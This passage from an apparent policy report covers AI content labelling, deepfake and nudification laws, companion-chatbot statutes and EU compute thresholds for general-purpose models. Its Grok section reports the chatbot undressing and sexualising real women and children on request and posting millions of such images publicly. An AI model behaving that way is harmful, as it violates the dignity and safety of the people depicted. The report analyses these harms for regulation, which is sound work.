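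Changes at particular steps are better evidence of progress. By March, Google was attaching C2PA metadata more consistently, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item from OpenAI. Five months earlier, only YouTube had flagged the Post's Sora clip. These improvements concern the easiest case, in which someone uploads content from a large company's tool without trying to hide its origin. People who want to deceive will probably choose a tool that adds no mark, so the share of deceptive posts that platforms label is probably lower than any of these figures.

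Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published in August 2026 with the human rights organisation WITNESS, tested whether the public can check a file for a company's mark. It covered thirteen companies, from Google and OpenAI to the music generator Suno. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one company had a detector that recognised all the images made by its own AI.

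Even a working watermark detector may identify only some AI-generated media. Google's tool in its Gemini chatbot recognised only content from Google's AI, even though OpenAI also uses SynthID, so a fact-checker had to check a suspected ChatGPT image on OpenAI's website. According to Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026), finding a watermark is very strong evidence that AI was involved, but finding none may only mean that someone used a different tool. Indicator reported that Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed 22 of 40 Meta AI images that had been cropped to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

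### YouTube fills the gaps by guessing

YouTube began requiring creators to declare realistic AI content in 2024, and until 2026 it relied mainly on those declarations. In *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, YouTube announced that from May 2026 its systems would add a label when they detected significant photorealistic AI use that a creator hadn't declared. It also moved the label from the description to just below the video, or onto the picture for short videos.

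Under the new system, the label is permanent if a video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that it is wholly AI-generated. Otherwise YouTube guesses from what it calls internal signals, and a creator who disagrees can change the label.

That seems fair to an animator whose work the software has wrongly flagged, but it also lets someone who set out to deceive viewers remove the label, unless YouTube checks the claim. If the internal signals include traces that current generators leave in the picture, YouTube will have to keep updating those signals, as detector developers do. The permanent labels don't have that problem, because they depend on a record, not on how convincing the video is.

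YouTube says that a label alone doesn't affect whether a video is recommended or can earn money. This makes creators less reluctant to declare AI use, but they also lose nothing by not declaring it.

### Deezer checks the music itself

Since January 2025, Deezer, a French music streaming service, has run its own detector on incoming music instead of relying on uploaders or AI companies to mark AI-generated tracks. In June 2025 it began labelling albums that contain wholly AI-generated tracks, and it keeps those tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Spotify instead lets artists say how they used AI through a feature called AI Credits (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated*).

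Deezer was receiving over 30,000 AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025, according to its *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025). By October 2026 the figure was nearly 90,000, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Deezer had by then kept more than 42 million tracks out of its recommendations, and it planned to add a switch before the end of the year that would let users remove AI music from their search results.

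Those tracks account for only 1–3% of listening on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters upload music and use fake listeners to collect royalties. If 85% is right, real people listening to AI music, deliberately or accidentally, account for well under 1% of streams. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes this low share to excluding AI tracks from recommendations. That is plausible, though tracks uploaded for fake listeners might never have found many real ones anyway.

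The detector looks for traces that a generator leaves in the audio, which are usually too faint for people to hear and differ between generators. It therefore relies on the kind of flaw that quickly goes out of date. Deezer says it can add almost any new generator if it has examples, and that it is getting better at catching generators it has no examples of. Its published counts can't confirm this because they include only the tracks it caught. The system around the detector should last, because Deezer can replace the detector and still check each upload, label tracks and apply a rule about what happens to labelled ones.

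AI detection software harms musicians when it wrongly flags their work. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) argues that these tools do more harm than good. Deezer puts its error rate at fewer than one human track in 10,000. If it receives 90,000 human tracks a day, that rate would still allow up to nine mistakes daily, or about 3,300 a year. A small artist who loses recommendations may lose most of their audience.

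Deezer has a commercial reason to detect AI-generated music. Streaming services pay artists from a shared pool, so every undetected fake stream takes money from other artists. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, which gives it a reason to describe the results favourably. A social media platform gains no comparable commercial benefit from labelling a fake video of a collapsed bridge.

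### The legal duties to mark AI content

Most of this labelling was voluntary until August 2026, when legal requirements took effect in the European Union and California. These requirements apply mainly to the companies that run AI generators.

| Date | Where | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | New AI systems must mark their output so that machines can detect it; organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them |
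| 2 August 2026 | California | AI services with over a million monthly users must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detector |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | The marking duty extends to systems already on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms must detect origin data in posts and show it to users |
| By 2028 | California | Duties also cover sites that host AI models and makers of cameras and recorders |

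The EU's rules come from Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms the two dates. The duty to disclose also covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty doesn't apply to a private individual who posts a deepfake for personal reasons.

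A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. According to IPTC's summary, companies that sign it agree to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, to leave existing marks in place when their AI edits a file, and to offer a free detector. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together, so that a fact-checker needn't try one company's website after another. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Midjourney, xAI, ByteDance or Alibaba. Companies that haven't signed must still obey Article 50 and show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

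California's legislature postponed the start of its law from 1 January to August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms* describes the next stage, which matters more for viewers. Large platforms will have to display whether content is AI-generated and let users inspect the data behind the label. These requirements cover the steps at which the Post's video and most of Indicator's images lost their labels.

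### Unable or unwilling?

Labelling of content from the big AI companies fails mostly because platforms have too little incentive to do it. Google and Meta own both generators and platforms, so they could label their own output without anyone else's cooperation, yet both regularly failed to. Fixing some of the March failures required reading just one more metadata field. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and lacked only "the will to prioritize it". David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, saw the results as proof that nobody can take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously.

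The technology also has faults. Cropping can destroy a watermark, and companies use incompatible versions of the same standard. IPTC acknowledges that no existing method is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable at once, as the AI Act requires. These faults put a perfect score out of reach, but they don't explain a score as low as 15 in 105. If the incentive is the main problem, platforms that operate in California should label far more from January. An audit in the spring could test this by using the March generators again.

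Labelling based on signatures still works when generators get stronger. OpenAI can sign the output of a much better video model just as it signed Sora's, and a platform that reads the signature doesn't have to change anything. Few of the adaptations that schools and detector developers have tried carry over so completely.

People who run open-weight models on their own computers can decide whether to add a mark. According to Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025), the first draft of the EU code suggested building the mark into these models during training. WITNESS (2026) later argued that the second draft still needed stronger requirements for open-weight models. Even a strict rule would affect only developers who obey it, and it would not change models already in circulation.

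Progress in AI indirectly weakens labelling here. A few years ago, someone who avoided tools that mark their output usually had to accept a worse fake. If open-weight image and video generators come to trail the best closed ones by only months, as open-weight models do on general tests, that person will lose very little quality.

When labelling is incomplete, viewers may draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 realistic clips in a feed are AI-made and platforms label 67 of them. Of the 933 unlabelled clips, 33, or about 3.5%, are AI-made. A viewer who treats unlabelled clips as real will nearly always be right, but the mistakes will include clips whose makers deliberately avoided a label. Maurice Jakesch, who studies computational social science at Bauhaus-University Weimar, warned in the March audit that incomplete labelling could have unexpected effects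 on trust.

The same standard can also mark genuine footage. Content Credentials can record which camera took a picture, and Sony and Nikon belong to the C2PA coalition. A camera's signature doesn't depend on fakers cooperating, so it could stay useful however good AI generators become. Arosha Bandara of the Open University, who studies labelling, told the Post that this might lead people to distrust every photograph and video until somebody proved it real. A bystander who films a shooting on an old phone couldn't provide that proof, though a news agency with new cameras could.

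## Laws on deepfakes

Labelling depends on companies agreeing to mark what their tools make, and people who make harmful fakes can use other tools. A legislature can instead ban the fakes themselves, but then it has to define what it is banning. Some deepfake laws cover a technique, such as AI, and others cover a medium, such as video. Still others cover a harm, such as showing somebody naked without their consent, however the picture was made.

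How a law defines deepfakes affects how long it stays useful. As AI improves, new fakes may fall outside the definition, as an audio clip falls outside a law about video. Even if the definition still covers every fake, there may be too many for victims, moderators and police officers to deal with one at a time. Legislators can amend the definition to cover new fakes, but that won't reduce the number of fakes.

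### A law about videos and a law about voices

Texas was the first US state to legislate on deepfakes in elections, according to TCPAWorld's *Texas Did It First* (2024). The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) made it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and get it published within 30 days of an election, with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Only three legislators voted against it.

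An earlier draft of Texas's deepfake law covered only videos "created with artificial intelligence". The final law dropped those words, so it also applies to videos edited by hand or staged with a lookalike. The law therefore still applies as video generators improve, but it covers only video.

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Texas's 2019 law wouldn't have covered such calls, because it applied only to video.

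The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services in the United States, responded within three weeks and didn't need a new law. Bagg, Fowler and Kim explain in *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling Prohibiting the Use of AI-Generated Voice in Robocalls* (2024) that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already forbade calling a home with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without consent, apart from some exemptions. On 8 February the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is artificial in this sense, with immediate effect. Goodwin notes in *FCC Confirms AI-Generated Robocall Voices Are Artificial Under the TCPA* (2024) that the ruling clarified the old prohibition without expanding it.

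The 1991 wording fits AI voices because it describes the voice's role in the call, which is to replace a person speaking live. That lets one caller ring thousands of homes, whether the voice sounds like a robot or exactly like the president. The FCC also closed a loophole by applying the restrictions to calls in which a human agent plays the artificial voice as if it were their own, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

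AI-generated voices in robocalls are still legal under the same restrictions as other artificial voices, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The FCC (2024) had announced that its ruling made them illegal. The 1991 law restricts calls rather than deception, so it wouldn't apply to the fake Biden recording if somebody posted it on social media. In 2025 the Supreme Court decided, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts needn't follow the FCC's reading of the law, so a judge could in principle decide that it doesn't cover AI voices.

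The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million under another law older than the AI boom, one that forbids callers to falsify the number they are calling from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025 of suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate, so the penalty came from general telephone rules rather than election law. This case doesn't show that old laws usually apply this well to AI, since people mostly remember the ones that did.

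### Election deepfakes in court

In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech limits how far legislators can broaden definitions to keep them from going out of date. In *Ex parte Stafford* (2023), a Texas appeals court struck down a neighbouring part of the section that contains the state's deepfake law, finding that part too broad, according to TCPAWorld. The ruling didn't concern the deepfake provision, which is narrower because it requires an intent to deceive, but a defendant could try a similar argument against it.

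California's laws did worse in court. In 2024 the state banned certain deceptive, digitally altered election material, and separately required large platforms to remove or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the ban that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The ban allowed labelled parody, but a label of the required size would have covered the whole frame of Kohls's video. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws, finding that the ban violated the First Amendment and that the platform law conflicted with a federal statute that protects websites from liability for their users' posts.

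Better AI makes such laws harder to draft, although neither of these two failed because AI had improved. When imitations were crude, viewers could often recognise a parody by its poor quality. Now a satirist and a fraudster can produce the same file, so the law has to distinguish them by intent and context, which are harder to prove.

### South Korea widens its definitions

South Korea has gone further than American courts would probably allow. Since January 2024, its election law has banned campaigning with realistic AI-generated sound, images or video, even if labeled, during the 90 days before an election. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison. The ban covers only fakes that are hard to tell from reality, so it applies to more AI output as generators improve. The law names AI, which the Texas legislature chose not to do.

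South Korea's 2020 law on sexual deepfakes defined the crime too narrowly, for a reason unrelated to technology. It banned creating such images for distribution, so prosecutors had to prove that the maker had meant to share them. In August 2024 journalists exposed groups on the messaging app Telegram, many organised by school or university, whose members swapped fake nudes of classmates and teachers. Within weeks the National Assembly dropped the requirement to prove that purpose, raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven, and made it a crime to possess or watch the images.

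Police recorded 180 sexual deepfake cases in 2023 and about 1,200 in 2024. Part of the increase is probably due to victims coming forward after the scandal, so these figures are a poor measure of how much the crime grew. About four-fifths of the 682 people arrested in 2024 were teenagers. Police can investigate hundreds of schoolchildren with some effort, but that approach wouldn't work for the number of deepfakes that appeared on another platform a year later.

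### The Take It Down Act

The main US law on sexual deepfakes is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It bans knowingly publishing intimate images of a person without their consent, or threatening to do so. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says in *Take It Down Act* that the ban covers both real and synthetic images and took effect immediately.

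The Act is mostly about the harm. Its definition of a fake includes those made with AI or any other technological means, so it will also cover fakes from new kinds of generators. It covers only fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real image of the victim, so, like South Korea's election law, it applies to more fakes as the technology improves.

The second part of the Act gave platforms a year to prepare for new duties. From 19 May 2026, they must let people request the removal of such images, and must remove an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the duties apply broadly to websites and apps that host users' content, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $53,088.

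The FTC began by sending letters. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reported that it had sent reminders about the Act to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. It also sent warnings to 12 websites that undress people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The FTC opened a website for complaints too, and in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) it asks victims to use the site if a platform hasn't removed an image after 48 hours. Meanwhile, federal prosecutors were bringing criminal cases. In July, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) reported that prosecutors had found the law useful but that some of the cases raised serious questions. None of this is yet good evidence of how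 quickly platforms remove images.

The rule about identical copies suits an older form of abuse, in which a man posts a real photograph of his former partner and other people copy it. After one report, the platform can use a digital fingerprint of the file to find every copy. But an AI generator can produce fifty different pictures from one holiday photograph, and because none is a copy of another, the victim may have to find and report all fifty.

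### Three million images in eleven days

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social media platform, X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People began asking Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly.

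Two estimates give the scale:

- The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, and conservatively put sexualised images of women at 1.8 million, or 41%.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total.

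The two figures are closer than they look, because the nonprofit also counted men and children. Its figure for women alone was just under 2 million. Its estimate for children, about 23,000, is less certain because it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, which the researchers classified with the help of AI.

Three million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day. If victims had reported every image and moderators had spent five minutes on each, X would have needed about 2,800 moderators working eight-hour days, which a large company could hire. But most of the images would have gone unreported, because women can't report pictures they don't know about. The 48-hour rule also wasn't yet in force, and it wouldn't have covered many of the pictures anyway, because the Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, and a bikini doesn't count as nudity.

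A change to the tool reduced the volume of deepfakes. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people. By then there was a global outcry, and Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, had contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The threat of a fine may well have made X act faster, though public anger was also putting pressure on it.

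Regulators used existing laws, and each law allowed them to ask a different question:

| Regulator | Law | Opened | What it is investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | UK Online Safety Act 2023 | 12 January 2026 | Whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images, and removed them quickly |
| European Commission | EU Digital Services Act | 26 January 2026 | Whether X managed the risks that Grok brought to its platform |
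| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law | 3 February 2026 | Whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok |

Ofcom could act because Grok had posted its pictures on X, where other users saw them. Grok is also available as a separate service, but Ofcom found that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images there. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the internet, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the main requirement is an age check. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* said that the standalone app was reportedly still undressing real people after X's restrictions.

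The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, but it didn't fully cover chatbots. A 1991 law, however, covered cloned voices. A law's age seems to matter less than whether it describes a type of service or what a service does to people.

In 2025 Parliament had also made it a crime to create intimate images of an adult without consent, or to request their creation. The government brought the offence into force on 6 February 2026, three and a half weeks after Ofcom opened its case. The offence applies whichever tool someone uses, and it let the government respond to Grok without starting a new bill. This is a fairly clear example of carry-over from weaker AI, since legislators had acted when nudification apps were the main worry.

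Investigations have moved more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the case was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to illegal content so that it could proceed faster. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but only after publishing provisional findings and hearing the company's reply.

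Before the scandal, the EU's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X's service or a related system. She also asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has.

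She is right that the existing rule was broad enough, but it relied on X to decide what to assess. X had built a new image tool into its platform, and nobody outside the company could force a risk assessment before the tool had produced millions of pictures. The Commission's investigation was still running in early December, more than ten months after it began.

### Banning the tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). A general image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards. These include training the system to refuse such requests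 and detecting abuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026).

This approach deals with volume more directly than a duty to remove images, because one effective safeguard can prevent a million images from being made. The word "adequate" can also keep its meaning as AI improves, as "valid and reliable" did in the rule for English university assessments. However, regulators have to keep deciding what is adequate, because a safeguard that passes this year may be easy to bypass next year.

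On the day the ban took effect, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were accessible from at least two EU countries. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz had tested the sites by uploading a photorealistic AI-generated image of a woman to each. Eight of the ten removed clothing, and six undressed her fully for free. The only protection they found was a box in which users confirm that they have consent. Shultz said the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

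According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), an audit on the first day of the ban found that only one site, which Estonian law governs, appeared to have gone offline. The sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than 6 million from the EU. A first-day audit can't show whether the ban will work, since regulators hadn't yet had time to fine anybody, but the operators are large businesses that had known the date for months.

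The people who run such sites are often anonymous or outside Europe, so rules that depend on complaints had already failed against them. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women. Only eight women had manipulated sexual images of themselves live on a site. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification app. The remaining cases were mostly search results for pages that no longer existed, or pages that may never have had any images.

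Authorities seized one well-known site, CFAKE, in June, but almost four months later a search still returned results from it for ten members. European data protection law lets victims ask a search engine to remove results, but only one address at a time. Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines automatically drop every result from a seized site, and that app stores, payment companies and web hosts take responsibility for the nudification services they support. The Commission has begun to look into this and has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools.

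Payment companies and app stores are useful points of control because they stay the same when image models change. They are also few, and have offices and bank accounts that a regulator can reach. They give regulators much less control over someone who downloads an open-weight image model and runs it at home for free. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover misuse of such models too, but there may be no provider to fine, and police would again have to find the individual user.

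In the United States, a ban on tools faces the same First Amendment objection as the election laws. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thinks nudification apps are bad but agrees with xAI about the law, which he considers far too broad. If the court agrees, Minnesota will have to write a new law while the tools keep improving.

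## Laws on chatbots and general-purpose AI

A ban on fake nudes can stay the same as image generators improve, because the harm doesn't change. Chatbots are harder to write laws for, because people have used each generation for something new. American states and the European Union have written rules for scripted bots that posted adverts and slogans, for fluent chatbots that teenagers treat as friends, and for general-purpose models that can also run agents.

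### A 2018 law for bots that sell and campaign

California passed a bot-disclosure law after automated accounts spread political messages on social media during the 2016 US presidential election. The governor approved it in September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. *I Am Robot* (2019), a client briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, described it as the first law of its kind in the country.

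The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate online with somebody in California while intending to mislead them about the bot being artificial. The ban applies only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A bot is defined as an automated online account with almost none of its posts or actions made by a person.

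The law applies regardless of how well the bot writes. A company whose chatbot poses as a human sales assistant to mislead customers about a product could break the law in 2026 just as it could have in 2019. But the law doesn't cover most of what fluent chatbots do. ChatGPT doesn't hide that it is AI, and a companion app can keep a lonely teenager talking until three in the morning without pretending to be human.

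There seems to be no public case of anyone paying a penalty under the bot law. The law has no penalties of its own, so enforcement depends mainly on the state's attorney general using a general unfair competition statute. Sellers may have complied, since a one-line notice is enough. But the lack of penalties may also reflect how much work it takes to bring a case over a misleading chat window, since a prosecutor would have to prove both an intent to mislead and a commercial or electoral purpose.

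In 2025 two members of the state Assembly proposed a bill to update the law. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), would have added a definition of generative AI. The Assembly passed it, but a Senate committee shelved it that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

### Companion chatbots and young users

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death, which followed long conversations with ChatGPT.

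New York and California both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's is known by its bill number, SB 243.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Covers | AI that simulates a sustained human relationship, for example by remembering past chats and asking about feelings | AI with humanlike replies that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations |
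| Notice that it is AI | At the start, and every three hours in a long session | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled |
| Self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect it and refer the user to crisis services | A published protocol to prevent such content and refer the user to crisis services |
| Minors | No separate duties | For users known to be minors: say that it is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images |
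| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue |

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* bars companies without a self-harm protocol from letting their companion chatbots talk to users, and the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* has a similar rule. Neither statute specifies how to detect a user in danger, so companies can improve their detection without waiting for a new law.

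Legislators weakened California's bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games, and some supporters then withdrew. The final law also exempts bots that companies use only for customer service. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the game exemption applies only if the bot can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit content.

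The definitions describe a relationship rather than a technology, which should help them last. But they assume that companion chatbots are a separate kind of product. The Future of Privacy Forum expects uncertainty about whether the laws cover general-purpose chatbots, because whether someone's repeated conversations count as "sustained" is partly a matter of opinion. One of the two deaths described above involved a general-purpose assistant, and assistants have since become better at remembering users and sounding warm. As AI improves, these laws may therefore cover more products, unless companies persuade a court that an assistant isn't a companion.

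California took the notice that the user is talking to AI from the 2018 law, keeping the "clear and conspicuous" wording almost unchanged but dropping the need to prove intent. The notice addresses the older problem of people mistaking a machine for a person, but somebody can know that a character is software and still depend on it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher at the think tank Interface, as saying that AI has "significant persuasive power, even when users know they're talking to a chatbot". If she is right, the notice will protect people less as chatbots become better company, even if companies always display it.

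It is too early to say much about the laws' effects. In late 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in 2026 it announced new measures for users who mention suicide, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Those steps go beyond what either state required, and the company was also facing lawsuits from parents, so the laws may have had little to do with them. California companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their crisis referrals, but the first reports are not due until July 2027.

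Within months, New York's senators returned to the subject with a 2026 bill that would ban companion features it defines as unsafe for minors, whom the first law left out. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots on the day he signed SB 243. An executive order of December 2025 also set up a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

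### The chats that Character.AI left behind

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and planned to auction its users' conversations. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the auction on 1 December was to include the chats of 2.1 million minors, and that the only disclosed bidder had existed for a day when it was picked. Officials said the sale would include explicit conversations with children, according to *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (Bell, 2026).

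The companion laws offered little help because they regulate what a chatbot may say to a user but not what happens to the record of the conversation. The self-harm protocols even require companies to analyse some of the most private things users type.

Older law was more useful. In 2000 Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop, tried to sell its customer records after promising never to share them, and the Federal Trade Commission and several states fought the sale. Congress responded in 2005 by restricting bankruptcy sales of personal data that would break a company's own privacy policy. The states used the same kind of argument against Character.AI, which they said had promised never to sell users' data. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. It said the buyer would not receive the accounts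 or data of under-18s. Adults' data will go to the buyer, and this may include what people told a chatbot at 17 if they have since turned 18.

### How the EU added general-purpose models to its AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by the use their makers intended. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. It placed few or no requirements on most other systems.

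A model that can write a poem or sort job applications has no single intended use, so the draft EU AI Act barely covered it. National governments were already discussing general-purpose AI when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but its success made the subject urgent. Parliament added rules for the models themselves in 2023, and the final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The duties depend on how much computing went into training a model, which the Act measures in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The two levels are:

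- **More than 10²³ FLOP.** The Commission's guidelines treat a model above this level that can generate language as general-purpose, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains. Its provider must document the model, help the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.
- **More than 10²⁵ FLOP.** The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. Its provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

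The higher figure creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests, and under Article 51 the Commission can designate a smaller model because of what it can do (DATUREX, *Art. 51 AI Act*). Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the duties may also apply to models a company never releases. This matters because companies keep their strongest models in-house for months before release.

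Computing power is a crude measure of what an AI model can do, but regulators can know how much a company plans to use before there is a model to test. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), written for the Commission, discusses requiring companies to notify it when they commit resources to a training run.

### A threshold from 2023

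OpenAI's GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore covered only the largest models of 2023. By April 2026, experts expected tens of models to cross it within months. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, though experts and national governments had urged it to.

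The threshold can also miss capable models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities "can also be reached with less compute". The regulation think tank CERRE (2025) argues that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. So a company with an ordinary model may have to do extra paperwork, while a more dangerous model falls outside the presumption.

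Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, add a further problem. They work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so their performance depends partly on how much computing they use to answer, but the threshold counts only the computing used to make them. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has it answer immediately, while another trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has it reason for a hundred times as long. The second model might well be better at finding software flaws, but only the first is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The second company could later increase the reasoning time again without changing its training figure.

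This matters less for the biggest companies, whose models are far above the threshold anyway, than for mid-sized developers and for models that small firms build out of larger ones. The training that teaches a model to reason does count towards the total. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, but only if someone notices the model first.

### Rules that assume a person can press stop

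The Act covers AI agents, although it doesn't define them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that this omission is deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design and an agent meets every part of its definition of an AI system. The Act's scope therefore carries over fully to agents, but problems arise with its detailed duties.

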